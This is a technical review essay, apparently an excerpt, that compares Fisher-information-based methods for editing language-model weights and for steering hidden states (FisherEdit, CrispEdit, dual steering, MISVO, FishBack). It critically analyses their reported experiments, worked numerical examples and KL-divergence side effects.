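This is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, applied to a problem with a direct solution. The penalty treats each weight separately, so each row of D can be solved on its own. Let d_i and e_i be the i-th rows of D and E, and let F_i be the diagonal matrix of Fisher values for that row. Setting the derivative to zero gives

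d_i = e_iKᵀ(KKᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λF_i)⁻¹

MEMIT inverts one matrix for all rows of the weight matrix, while this formula requires inverting a different matrix for each row. In Llama 3 8B, each of these matrices has more than 14,000 rows and columns. The Woodbury identity reduces each inversion to that of a matrix with one row and column per edited key, at most about 1,000 in these experiments.

Suppose one row has two weights with Fisher values 9 and 1, the key is (1, 1), the required change in the output is 1, and λ is 0.1. The solution changes the weights by about (0.09, 0.83), which achieves 92% of the required output change at a predicted KL of 0.38 nats. Replacing both Fisher values with their average, 5, changes the weights by (0.4, 0.4), which achieves 80% at 0.80 nats.

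FisherEdit includes output sensitivity, which MEMIT's update omits. But because FisherEdit's penalty is diagonal, it omits which inputs tend to be active together on the reference text, which MEMIT's matrix C records. A K-FAC penalty would include both and would be a natural next test.

Yang and colleagues estimate F from 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using the correct answers as labels. This gives the empirical Fisher, which is better suited to ranking weights than to measuring KL divergence. Estimating F takes 18 minutes, compared with nearly 11 hours to prepare AlphaEdit's projector. The Fisher values stayed fairly stable during editing. Of the weights that started in the top 10% by Fisher value, 72–75% were still there after 1,000 edits, and updating F after every batch of edits gave slightly worse results.

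### What the Fisher weights add

On CounterFact, the average of efficacy, generalisation and specificity was as follows.

| Model | AlphaEdit, published penalty strength | AlphaEdit, best strength tested | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.73 | 88.54 | 88.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.84 | 77.32 | 79.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 82.69 | 83.10 | 84.08 |

FisherEdit had the best average on all three models, but tuning one number in AlphaEdit removed about three quarters of FisherEdit's lead on Llama. FisherEdit kept much more of its lead on Qwen, most of which is in generalisation. It also did less damage to Llama's general abilities. With FisherEdit, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, a smaller rise than with AlphaEdit.

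To test whether the Fisher values matter, Yang and colleagues replaced them all with 1. On Llama, the average fell from 88.83 to 87.71, almost entirely because specificity fell from 75.7 to 72.2. But they kept λ the same, so the replacement probably changed the penalty's overall strength as well as how it was spread over the weights. A second test, which is less open to that objection, reset only the top 1% of Fisher values to the median. The average fell to 88.13, which suggests that the most sensitive weights need extra protection.

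There are two reasons to doubt the size of this effect. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the edits and ran FisherEdit three more times, its mean specificity was 73.9, which is 1.8 points lower than in the main run. That drop is half the gap between Fisher and uniform weights. AlphaEdit with λ = 0.001 is also almost the same method as the uniform penalty if its projector is close to the identity, yet its specificity was 75.0, against 72.2 for the uniform penalty. Either the few directions AlphaEdit forbids protect neighbouring facts, or some other difference between the runs is as large as most of the Fisher effect. A better test of the Fisher weights would compare them with a separately tuned uniform penalty on Qwen, where FisherEdit's lead is largest.

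### Hard projection or soft penalty

Ikram and colleagues prefer a hard constraint because a penalty's strength needs careful tuning and computing the loss on a large reference set at every step takes a lot of compute. FisherEdit largely avoids the second problem because it computes F once and doesn't use the reference text again. It also used the same penalty strength, λ = 0.001, for every model and benchmark. CrispEdit has a setting to tune as well, γ, which Ikram and colleagues set to 0.7 on ZsRE and 0.9 on the other two datasets.

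Yang and colleagues object that a hard projection removes directions that the edit needs. CrispEdit's results partly support this. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.99 on ZsRE lowered the share of correct answers from 80.5% to 37.8%. But Yang and colleagues' evidence comes from AlphaEdit, which blocks whole input directions. CrispEdit blocks particular pairings of input and output, so it can protect the same behaviour while removing fewer useful directions. At moderate values of γ, it made most of the edits and preserved the model's mathematical ability.

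The soft penalty has a clearer advantage in limiting the size of an edit. Each further step in a sensitive direction adds more to the penalty, whereas a projection allows an unlimited step in any direction just below the cut-off. Neither paper shows which works better, because Yang and colleagues didn't test CrispEdit and the two papers use different grading methods. An experimenter could find out by using the same K-FAC matrix once as a mask and once as a penalty, and comparing the damage at equal edit success.

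### Flat directions can hold facts

Both CrispEdit and FisherEdit assume that a direction with low average curvature is safe to change. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They deleted these flat directions to stop models from reciting training text word for word, which raises copyright and privacy problems.

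Their method uses the same pairs of K-FAC eigenvectors as CrispEdit but applies the mask to the weights themselves. It writes each MLP matrix as a sum over the pairs, keeps the highest-curvature pairs that together account for a chosen fraction of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this worked far better than BalancedSubnet, a recent method that needs examples of what to forget, at suppressing memorised text that the researchers hadn't singled out for removal. It also did less harm to the model's general prediction of text.

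Deleting flat directions can remove memorised passages, even though earlier work linked memorised examples to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorised passage has high curvature in its own direction, which few other prompts use, so that direction is flat on average. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the others, while another has a curvature of 1 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so the first looks much safer to change. For a step of length 0.2 along it, the penalty is about 2 nats on that one prompt but only 0.0002 nats on average.

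Deleting the flat directions also consistently harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. The model could still reason logically, and it could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer. The directions CrispEdit allows to change therefore seem to hold much of the model's knowledge of specific facts.

An edit is much milder than a deletion because it adds a change to these flat directions without erasing what they already hold. That may be why Llama kept its GSM8K score after editing with CrispEdit, even though arithmetic depends on flat directions. CrispEdit's low specificity on CounterFact could be due to edits overwriting other facts stored in the same directions, although Ikram and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Measuring the KL separately on prompts about neighbouring facts would reveal such damage, which an average over Wikipedia text can hide.

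## Steering the last hidden state

Steering changes one activation at a time, so it can use the Fisher matrix of the model's current prediction instead of the average over reference text that a weight edit uses. This is simplest at the last hidden state z, because only the output layer and the softmax come after it. There, the pullback metric G is the output Fisher H, and multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as two passes through the output layer.

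### A probe is not a displacement

Researchers often look for a concept inside a model with a linear probe, a vector q whose inner product with z predicts whether the concept is present:

P(concept) = σ(qᵀz + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and b is a constant. A common way to strengthen the concept is to add a multiple of q to z. Park and colleagues object that this confuses a probe, which turns a hidden state into a number, with the vector that steering needs, which is a displacement from one hidden state to another. Both vectors have the same number of entries, but they change differently when the coordinates change.

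In the three-token model, the probe q = (0, −1, 1) reads the log-odds of the third token against the second. Adding q to z lowers the second logit by 1 and raises the third by 1. Doubling the third coordinate of z and halving the third token's vector leaves every prediction the same, but the probe has to become (0, −1, 0.5) to keep giving the same readings. Adding this new probe still lowers the second logit by 1 but raises the third by only 0.25, so an equivalent probe on an equivalent network produces a different intervention.

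Turning a probe q into a displacement requires a metric, and adding q directly to the hidden state amounts to choosing the Euclidean metric. A steering vector that is the difference between two average activations is already a displacement, so no metric is needed to convert it.

### Primal and dual coordinates

A softmax prediction can also be described by its mean token vector, w̄ = Σ_a p_a w_a. z and w̄ determine each other, apart from changes to z that don't affect the prediction. Park and colleagues call z the primal coordinates and w̄ the dual coordinates. In the three-token model, z is the list of logits and w̄ is the list of probabilities. A small change δ in z changes w̄ by Hδ.

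A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually a curve in the other, so there are two ways to go halfway between two predictions. Suppose that after one prompt a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.89, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.10, and that after another prompt the two cities swap places. Halfway along the straight line in z, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original values. That gives "the" 0.35 and each city 0.33. Averaging the probabilities instead, which is the dual midpoint in a model this small, gives each city 0.45 and leaves "the" at 0.10. (With more tokens than dimensions, the dual midpoint matches the mean token vector of this average but not necessarily every probability.)

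The primal midpoint favours tokens that fit both prompts, roughly an "and", while the dual midpoint keeps tokens that fit either one, roughly an "or". Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. A picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable at the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than for either caption alone.

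The two midpoints differ because they minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. The primal midpoint minimises the total KL from the new prediction to the two originals, which is large if the new prediction favours a token that one original nearly rules out. The dual midpoint minimises the total from the originals to the new prediction, which is large if the new prediction nearly rules out a token that one original favours.

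### Dual steering

Dual steering adds the probe to the dual coordinates:

w̄(z_new) = w̄(z) + tq

In the three-token model, suppose we want the second and third tokens to be equally likely.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Multiple of q added to z | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| Multiple of q added to w̄ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.037 |

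Dual steering moves probability directly from the second token to the third. Euclidean steering reaches the same odds between those two tokens, but it also moves more than a third of their combined probability to the first token.

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given probe reading c at the least KL from the original prediction, provided that a minimum exists. The proof uses the exact formula KL = A(z_new) − A(z) − w̄(z)ᵀ(z_new − z). Add the constraint qᵀz_new = c with a multiplier t and set the derivative with respect to z_new to zero. Since the gradient of A is w̄, the result is

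w̄(z_new) − w̄(z) = tq

This holds for steps of any size, and the required reading c determines t. If we minimise the Euclidean distance instead, the same calculation gives z_new − z = tq, which is ordinary steering. For a very small step, the change in w̄ is Hδ, so δ is proportional to H⁻¹q, the natural gradient. Dual steering is therefore a long series of tiny natural gradient steps, with H recalculated after each one.

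### When least KL means fewest side effects

The KL in that theorem includes the change that the experimenter wants. To draw a conclusion about side effects alone, Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "run" and "runs", and neutral tokens. They then assume that the prediction factorises. The probability of "runs" must equal the probability of either form of the verb times a probability of third person that is the same for every pair. The KL then splits into two parts:

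KL = m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Here m is the total probability of the pairs before steering. The off-target term measures how much steering changes the probabilities of the neutral tokens and the total probability of each pair. If the probe is exact, fixing its reading also fixes the concept term, so minimizing the total KL also minimizes the off-target change. The three-token example has a single pair and meets both assumptions. Dual steering causes no off-target change there, and the extra 0.010 nats from Euclidean steering are entirely off-target.

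The assumptions are demanding when there are many pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that a prediction factorises only if every pair has the same log-odds. If "runs" is three times as likely as "run", then "walks" must be three times as likely as "walk". They also show that the log-odds can be equal at one hidden state and unequal right beside it, but the theorem requires them to be equal at every state with the chosen reading. Together with an exact probe, that forces the two token vectors in every pair to differ by exactly q, which is unlikely in a real vocabulary. In the English-to-French experiments, both "buy" and "purchase" pair with "acheter", so they would need identical vectors. The result about side effects depends on these assumptions, but the least-KL result doesn't.

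The direction of the KL also matters. Measured from the new prediction back to the original, the KL is 0.041 nats for the Euclidean step in the table and 0.051 for the dual step, which reverses their order. Straight lines in z are optimal for a different problem, reaching a chosen average, such as a gap between two tokens' probabilities, with the least KL in this reverse direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same geometry to robots. It models the robot's policy as an exponential family, for which a straight-line change can raise the expected value of a physical quantity without ever lowering it along the way. In a pretrained robot model, straight-line steering was competitive with much more flexible nonlinear methods.

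Park and colleagues explain why the reverse problem lacks similar protection against side effects. In the reverse KL, the weight m is the pairs' total probability after steering, so moving probability away from the pairs lowers the objective. This shift in probability is the leak shown in the table. Dual steering causes no off-target change in that example, whichever direction one uses.

### When the prediction rests on a few tokens

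The mean token vector is a weighted average, so it can't leave the region enclosed by the token vectors. Adding a large multiple of q to it may describe a prediction that no hidden state can produce. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps in z:

1. Compute H at the current hidden state.
2. Solve (H + μI)v = q, where μ is the damping.
3. Move z a fixed Euclidean distance along v, and repeat until the concept is probable enough.

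The Fisher metric sets only the direction of each step here. The stopping rule sets the total size.

Without damping, the method often fails at the first step. Suppose a model gives "father" probability 0.6 and "uncle" 0.4, with almost none left for other words. H then captures only differences between those two tokens. A probe for male versus female points from "father" towards "mother", but no change in z can move w̄ in that direction to first order, so Hv = q has no solution.

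Damping produces an ordinary Euclidean step along the part of q where H is close to zero. Repeated steps make "mother" and "aunt" more likely until they contribute noticeably to H, and dual steering can then replace the Euclidean steps. Park and colleagues measured how closely the change in w̄ matched q. The match was imperfect at first, improved over the first few steps, and worsened again as the path approached another edge of the region.

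The experiments used μ = 0.005. In a model whose hidden state is its list of logits, this would outweigh H for any token with a probability below about 0.5%. If the desired tokens start out that improbable, the Fisher metric therefore has little influence early in the path.

The calculation is manageable. The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, a language model with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Using only the 20,000 most probable tokens gave almost exactly the same H, and 20 conjugate gradient iterations were enough to solve for each step.

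### Tests on language and images

For Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues took contexts from web text and tried to change verbs to the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, or English words to French. For MetaCLIP-2, they changed an object or colour, such as a dog to a cat or blue to red. They compared dual and Euclidean steering at the same concept probability, using three measures of side effects: the total probability of the pairs, the off-target KL, and changes in the ranking of off-target tokens.

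In the main comparisons, dual steering did better on all three. One prompt, about what it costs taxpayers to build something, ended with the word "and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to "to". When the aim was to change a cat into a dog, the top image at one stage of Euclidean steering contained both animals.

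Park and colleagues estimated q in two ways, as a difference between average dual coordinates and as a difference between average hidden states. Their main comparisons used the first, which is the wrong kind of vector for Euclidean steering to add to z. Dual steering's advantage was smaller with the second, which is closer to ordinary practice. Euclidean steering then also kept the pairs' total probability steady and the off-target KL low for several concepts. Dual steering still preserved the ranking of off-target tokens better.

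Euclidean steering also tends to do well when nearly all the probability is already on the pairs, because little of it is likely to shift to neutral tokens. The language tests used contexts in which the top predictions were up to three tokens from the pairs, with a combined probability of at least 70%. They therefore don't show how either method affects contexts where the concept barely matters, even though a deployed steering vector would routinely be applied in such contexts.

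The probes were not exact, since states reached by dual steering usually had a lower concept probability than natural contexts with the same probe reading. This violates an assumption of the side-effect theorem, but it doesn't undermine the comparison, which matched the methods on concept probability instead of probe reading. The results are good evidence that the Fisher direction reduces side effects for simple word-level concepts. Refusal and honesty are harder cases because no list of token pairs captures them.

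### Steering towards a reward

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MISVO, a method for developers who have no probe, only a program that scores complete responses. For each prompt, MISVO learns a separate intervention δ_t on the last hidden state at each position t of the response, while the model's weights stay fixed.

AISP, an earlier method from *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), also steers the last hidden state. It adds random noise to the hidden states, scores the resulting responses, and moves the average noise towards the samples that scored well. Its KL penalty compares two Gaussian distributions of noise rather than two predictions, so it reduces to a Euclidean penalty, Σ_t ‖δ_t‖²/(2σ²), where δ_t is the average noise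 at token t and σ² is the variance of the noise.

MISVO replaces the Euclidean length with the Fisher norm and maximises

expected reward − (λ/2) Σ_t δ_tᵀH̄_tδ_t

where H̄_t is the output Fisher at position t, averaged over responses from the unsteered model. Each round has three stages:

1. Sample several responses with the current interventions and score them.
2. At each position, take the sampled token's vector minus the mean token vector, multiply it by how far the response's score exceeded the average of the others, and average over responses. This estimates the reward gradient g_t.
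3. Add a small multiple of g_t − λH̄_tδ_t to δ_t.

The first round is run without steering, so its responses are also used to estimate H̄_t. MISVO uses the ordinary gradient of the reward, and the Fisher matrix appears only in the penalty. MISVO therefore never inverts H̄_t and needs no damping. The penalty affects both the direction and the size of δ_t, since it shrinks the sensitive components most.

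The penalty measures the variance of the logit changes, which is a poor guide to KL when those changes are large. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5, and a step raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The variance is 1 and the predicted KL is 0.5 nats, while the actual KL from the steered prediction to the original is 0.33 nats. If the logits change by 5 instead, the formula predicts 12.5 nats, but the actual KL is 0.69. In other cases, the formula underestimates the KL.

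### From one token to a whole response

Steering one token also changes the text that the model conditions on later. The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KL at each position, averaged over text from the steered model. Its gradient with respect to δ_t combines the direct effect on token t with the effect of that token on the KL at later positions. Estimating the second effect requires random samples and is noisy, so MISVO leaves it out. MISVO also evaluates the Fisher matrix without steering and on unsteered text.

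Entesari and colleagues prove that these shortcuts change the gradient by at most

3B³‖δ_t‖² + √V B³‖δ_t‖ Σ_{s<t} ‖δ_s‖ + B³ Σ_{s>t} ‖δ_s‖²

Here B is the largest singular value of the output layer's matrix and V is the size of the vocabulary. The first term covers the steering at position t, the second covers the change in the preceding text, and the third covers the omitted effect on later tokens. Halving every intervention halves the leading part of the gradient but quarters this bound, so the approximation is accurate for small enough interventions.

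In one experiment, MISVO's interventions had a combined Euclidean length of 340 over at most 512 positions, or about 15 per position. The bound offers no useful guarantee for interventions that large, and Entesari and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover large interventions or errors that accumulate over many updates.

### Reward results

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with AISP and with best-of-N, which samples N responses from the unsteered model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Every method could sample the same number of responses per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. Each method's score is the highest reward among its samples.

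| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (reward model's score) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Writing code (unit tests passed) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

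The AISP figures for code come from the better of two settings. Entesari and colleagues count MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, but it only ties with best-of-N in one of those six. For the two smaller models, the code results vary by two to three points between random seeds, about as much as some of the gains.

On LFM2.5, the average reward of MISVO's samples rose from round to round, while AISP's average fell in later rounds. This suggests that MISVO's steering improved the typical response, which the highest reward in a search doesn't show. On the question-answering task, the same reward model guided the search and graded the result, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the reward model's flaws.

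MISVO also takes more computation than best-of-N for the same number of samples. On LFM2.5, it took 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 gigabytes of memory, while best-of-N took 24 seconds and 3.7 gigabytes. In the same time, best-of-N could draw about twice as many responses.

### Fisher and Euclidean penalties compared

Entesari and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model's predictions, using LFM2.5 and 100 prompts. They generated responses without steering, applied the final interventions to the same text, and summed the KL over all positions.

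| Method | Highest reward found | Euclidean length of final interventions | KL on unsteered text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Steering with an estimated KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |

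The Fisher penalty clearly limited the change in output, cutting the KL by 71% compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. It is less certain that the penalty raised the reward. The gain is only 0.29, while rewards vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 3, and the table doesn't give a confidence interval for the difference in reward on the same prompts.

The table doesn't show that a Fisher penalty is better than a Euclidean one. The Euclidean penalty was evidently far stronger at the setting tested, since it kept the interventions to a seventh of the length. It changed the output much less and produced a lower reward, as one would expect from a stronger penalty of any kind. Weakening it to zero would reproduce steering with no penalty, which gave a reward of 9.31 and a KL of 162.2. At some strength in between, the KL would be 47.5 nats, but nobody has measured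 the reward there. It could be higher than the rewards at both end points, as MISVO's is.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap might be small. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the length, so stretching the Euclidean-penalty interventions from 48 to 340 would give a KL of about 46 nats, almost the same as MISVO's. Shrinking the unpenalized interventions to that length would give about 83. By this estimate, the two penalties led to about equally sensitive directions, and both were less sensitive than those found with no penalty. But the quadratic formula is unreliable over such a large change in length, and the calculation doesn't estimate the reward.

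The estimated KL penalty was the closest match to the KL in the table's last column, yet it left a KL of 120.1. Noise in the estimate may be responsible, though Entesari and colleagues didn't identify the cause. Neither the Fisher penalty nor the Euclidean penalty has this noise, so a Fisher penalty could beat the estimated KL penalty for reasons other than its geometry. More exact versions of the Fisher penalty didn't help. In a single run on 500 prompts, the fixed matrix gave a reward of 9.26, compared with 9.06 when the matrix was recomputed on steered text and 8.92 when it was recomputed on steered text with steered predictions.

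The table is hard to read as a trade-off between reward and KL, for two reasons. The reward comes from the best response in the whole search, possibly from an early round, while the KL is measured for the final interventions. The KL is also computed on text from the unsteered model, so it leaves out contexts that only the steered model would reach.

The table has no KL entry for best-of-N because best-of-N doesn't intervene on the model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL between its chosen responses and the original model's is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 4.55 nats for n = 256. This KL is over whole responses, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, best-of-256 achieved a reward of 8.89 while staying fairly close to the original model, so "minimally invasive" is too favorable a description of a method that ends at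 47.5 nats.

A fair test would run both penalties at many strengths, measure the reward and the KL of the same steered model, and compare the rewards at equal KL.

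## Steering intermediate layers with the pullback metric

Most steering acts on a middle layer. There, we can use the pullback metric G = JᵀHJ to find the step that produces a required change in a concept while changing the prediction least, as dual steering does at the last hidden state.

### The least-disturbance step

If a probe β reads a concept from the last hidden state, the concept gradient at an earlier layer is q = Jᵀβ. For a small step δ, the probe's reading changes by qᵀδ. To change it by ρ, we solve

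minimise ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives Gδ = νq, where ν is the multiplier, so δ = νG⁻¹q. The constraint then fixes ν, and the step is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

The step has a predicted KL of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q). It is the natural gradient step for a fixed gain, with G in place of F. Replacing G with the identity gives ρq / (qᵀq), a step along the concept gradient.

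Take an activation with two coordinates, G = diag(100, 1) and ρ = 1.

| Concept gradient | Method | Step | Euclidean norm | Predicted KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Euclidean | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| (1, 1) | Fisher | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| (1, 1) | Fisher with damping of 10 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0) | Either | (1, 0) | 1 | 50 |

As in the two-weight example with the same numbers, the Fisher step costs 25.5 times less than the Euclidean one, even though it is longer. Damping of 10 gives up part of that saving, and when the concept depends only on the first coordinate there is nothing to gain. (A KL of 12.6 nats is far too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. With ρ = 0.1, every cost is a hundredth as large and the ratios are the same.)

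Wang and colleagues and Picozzi both prove that any other step with the same gain raises the predicted KL by an extra ½eᵀGe, where e is its difference from the best step. An error therefore matters only to the extent that the output is sensitive to it. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate that doesn't affect the concept and has an entry of 0.0001 in G. Adding 10 to the Fisher step in that coordinate makes the step ten times as long and nearly perpendicular to the original, but raises the predicted KL by only 0.005 nats. A steering vector can thus have a low cosine similarity with the optimal direction and still be nearly optimal.

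Most steering vectors in use are differences between average activations, not concept gradients. In the first example, a vector along the second coordinate would produce a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, almost the minimum, while one along the first would produce 50 nats, four times as much as the Euclidean step. A test of the Fisher direction should therefore compare it with ordinary steering vectors as well as the Euclidean gradient.

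### How uneven the metric is

The Fisher direction can help only if some directions affect the output much more than others. Wang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of G, which equals the number of dimensions if every direction affects the output equally and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and rose to 131 at layer 11. The largest eigenvalue was about 50 to 100 million times the smallest.

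In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 dimensions. The approximation for these models keeps only 50 directions, so the estimate could not exceed 50. Still, values this far below that limit suggest that a few directions account for most of the output's sensitivity.

These measurements rule out a metric proportional to the identity. But they aren't enough to predict a large gain, because the gain also depends on how the concept gradient is spread over sensitive and insensitive directions.

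### How FishBack steers

FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the least-disturbance formula repeatedly:

1. At the current activation, compute q and G and solve (G + μI)v = q, with the damping μ set to the median positive eigenvalue of G.
2. Split v into a part along q and a part perpendicular to q. Recombine them in fixed proportions, so that the step has a cosine of 0.3 with q in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models.
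3. Move the activation along this direction and repeat, for up to 30 steps.

Wang and colleagues added the second stage, which is not in the derivation, because v can be almost perpendicular to q, and changing the concept then takes impractically long steps.

GPT-2 is small enough to compute G exactly at every step. For the 8-billion-parameter models, FishBack uses matrix-vector products instead. Each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the upper layers, and includes only the 1,000 most probable tokens. A randomised method recovers the 50 leading directions of G from 140 of these products, and FishBack restricts the solve to them. FishBack computes J only once per prompt and updates H and q after each step. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate.

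The initial decomposition takes about as much compute as 280 partial forward passes, and the result applies to a single next-token prediction. A conventional steering vector, once found, requires only one vector addition per token.

### Comparisons at equal concept change

The tests used the three verb changes from the dual steering experiments (third person, "-ing" form and past tense) and the same kind of prompts, in which the relevant word pairs already had at least 70% of the probability.

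Wang and colleagues used every method to steer each prompt toward concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where the concept probability is the target forms' share of the word pairs' total probability. They tuned each method's step size separately and searched between steps for the point that exactly met each target. They compared two methods only on prompts where both reached the targets. They measured side effects with an off-target KL, which they calculated by removing the word pairs from the vocabulary, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and taking the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering.

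The table shows each alternative's off-target KL as a multiple of FishBack's, at the median. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
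| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

FishBack had a clear advantage over each existing method, though it lost 29–31% of its comparisons with Contrastive Activation Addition. It also produced less off-target KL than the best existing method for each case in 64–67% of cases. That comparison is harder to win, because no user could know in advance which method would do best.

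The last row isolates the effect of the metric, because both versions use the same concept gradient and iterative procedure. On GPT-2, where every calculation is exact, the metric reduced off-target KL by about a quarter at the median. The 2.45 on Qwen is less reliable because it comes only from the cases in which the Euclidean version reached its target. It did so in only 23–36% of cases, fewer than any of the five existing methods. Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to slow progress along the concept gradient within the 30 steps. Longer steps should have helped, so the Euclidean version may have been poorly tuned on this model.

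### What the off-target measure leaves out

Because the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the off-target KL doesn't measure probability that moves between the word pairs and the rest of the vocabulary. If steering took 20 percentage points from the verbs and spread them over all other words in proportion to their existing probabilities, the off-target KL would be zero. Such leakage was one of the main faults of Euclidean steering in the tests at the last hidden state.

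The measure is also only loosely connected to the theorem meant to justify it. Wang and colleagues prove that, if predictions factorise, minimising the total KL also minimises the total off-target change, which has three parts: probability moving between the pairs and other words, probability moving from one pair to another, and the off-target KL among other words. The measure covers only the last part, which has a weight of at most 30% because they selected test prompts in which the pairs had at least 70% of the probability. This contradicts their claim that the last part dominates because the pairs have only a small share of the probability. The ratios in the table are therefore useful experimental results, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

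It also weakens their case for testing only three concepts. They argue that testing more could not affect the result, because the Fisher step is provably never worse than the Euclidean one for any concept. But the proof covers only the total KL of a small step in the exact optimal direction. The experiments used large changes, a modified direction and a narrower measure, so testing more concepts would be informative.

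### Why the advantage disappears in late layers

FishBack lost nearly all of its advantage about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. Wang and colleagues compared it with each alternative separately for every concept and layer, and only 3 of the 36 comparisons at these depths remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The Llama measurements don't support their explanation that G becomes more even in late layers, which would lower the largest possible gain. The ratio of largest to smallest retained eigenvalue was about 4,000 at both layer 16, where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and layer 24, where 1 was. A ratio of that size would still allow a gain of up to about 1,000-fold. A second part of their explanation has more support. At the latest layers, the gain tended to be larger for prompts whose concept gradient lay in output-sensitive directions,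 with rank correlations of 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen. On GPT-2, however, the correlation was weak or negative.

FishBack's second stage may be partly responsible. Every step that achieves the required gain is the Euclidean step plus a correction perpendicular to q. The formula gives the right size for this correction, but the fixed proportions multiply it by some factor k. By the excess-cost formula, the step's cost above the minimum is (k − 1)² times that of the Euclidean step. The step is therefore optimal at k = 1 and no better than the Euclidean step at k = 2. In the two-coordinate example, a fixed cosine of 0.5 gives k = 1.8. The step becomes (−0.37, 1.37) and costs 7.6 nats, which loses most of the saving.

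Wang and colleagues report the median cosine between v and q at each layer, from which we can estimate k.

| Model | Layer | Cosine of v with q | Estimated k | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 10 of 16 |
| | 6 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 14 of 16 |
| | 9 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 16 of 18 |
| | 11 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 18 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 15 of 17 |
| | 16 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 10 of 18 |
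| | 24 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0.68 | 1.6 | 15 of 18 |
| | 18 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 18 of 18 |
| | 27 | 0.87 | 3.1 | 2 of 18 |

FishBack lost its advantage at the two layers where k is well above 2. The match is imperfect, since k is also about 2 at Qwen's layer 18, where FishBack won every comparison. The estimate relies on medians and the quadratic formula, and most of the comparisons are with methods other than the Euclidean version. Running FishBack with the unmodified direction v would show how much of the loss comes from the fixed proportions.

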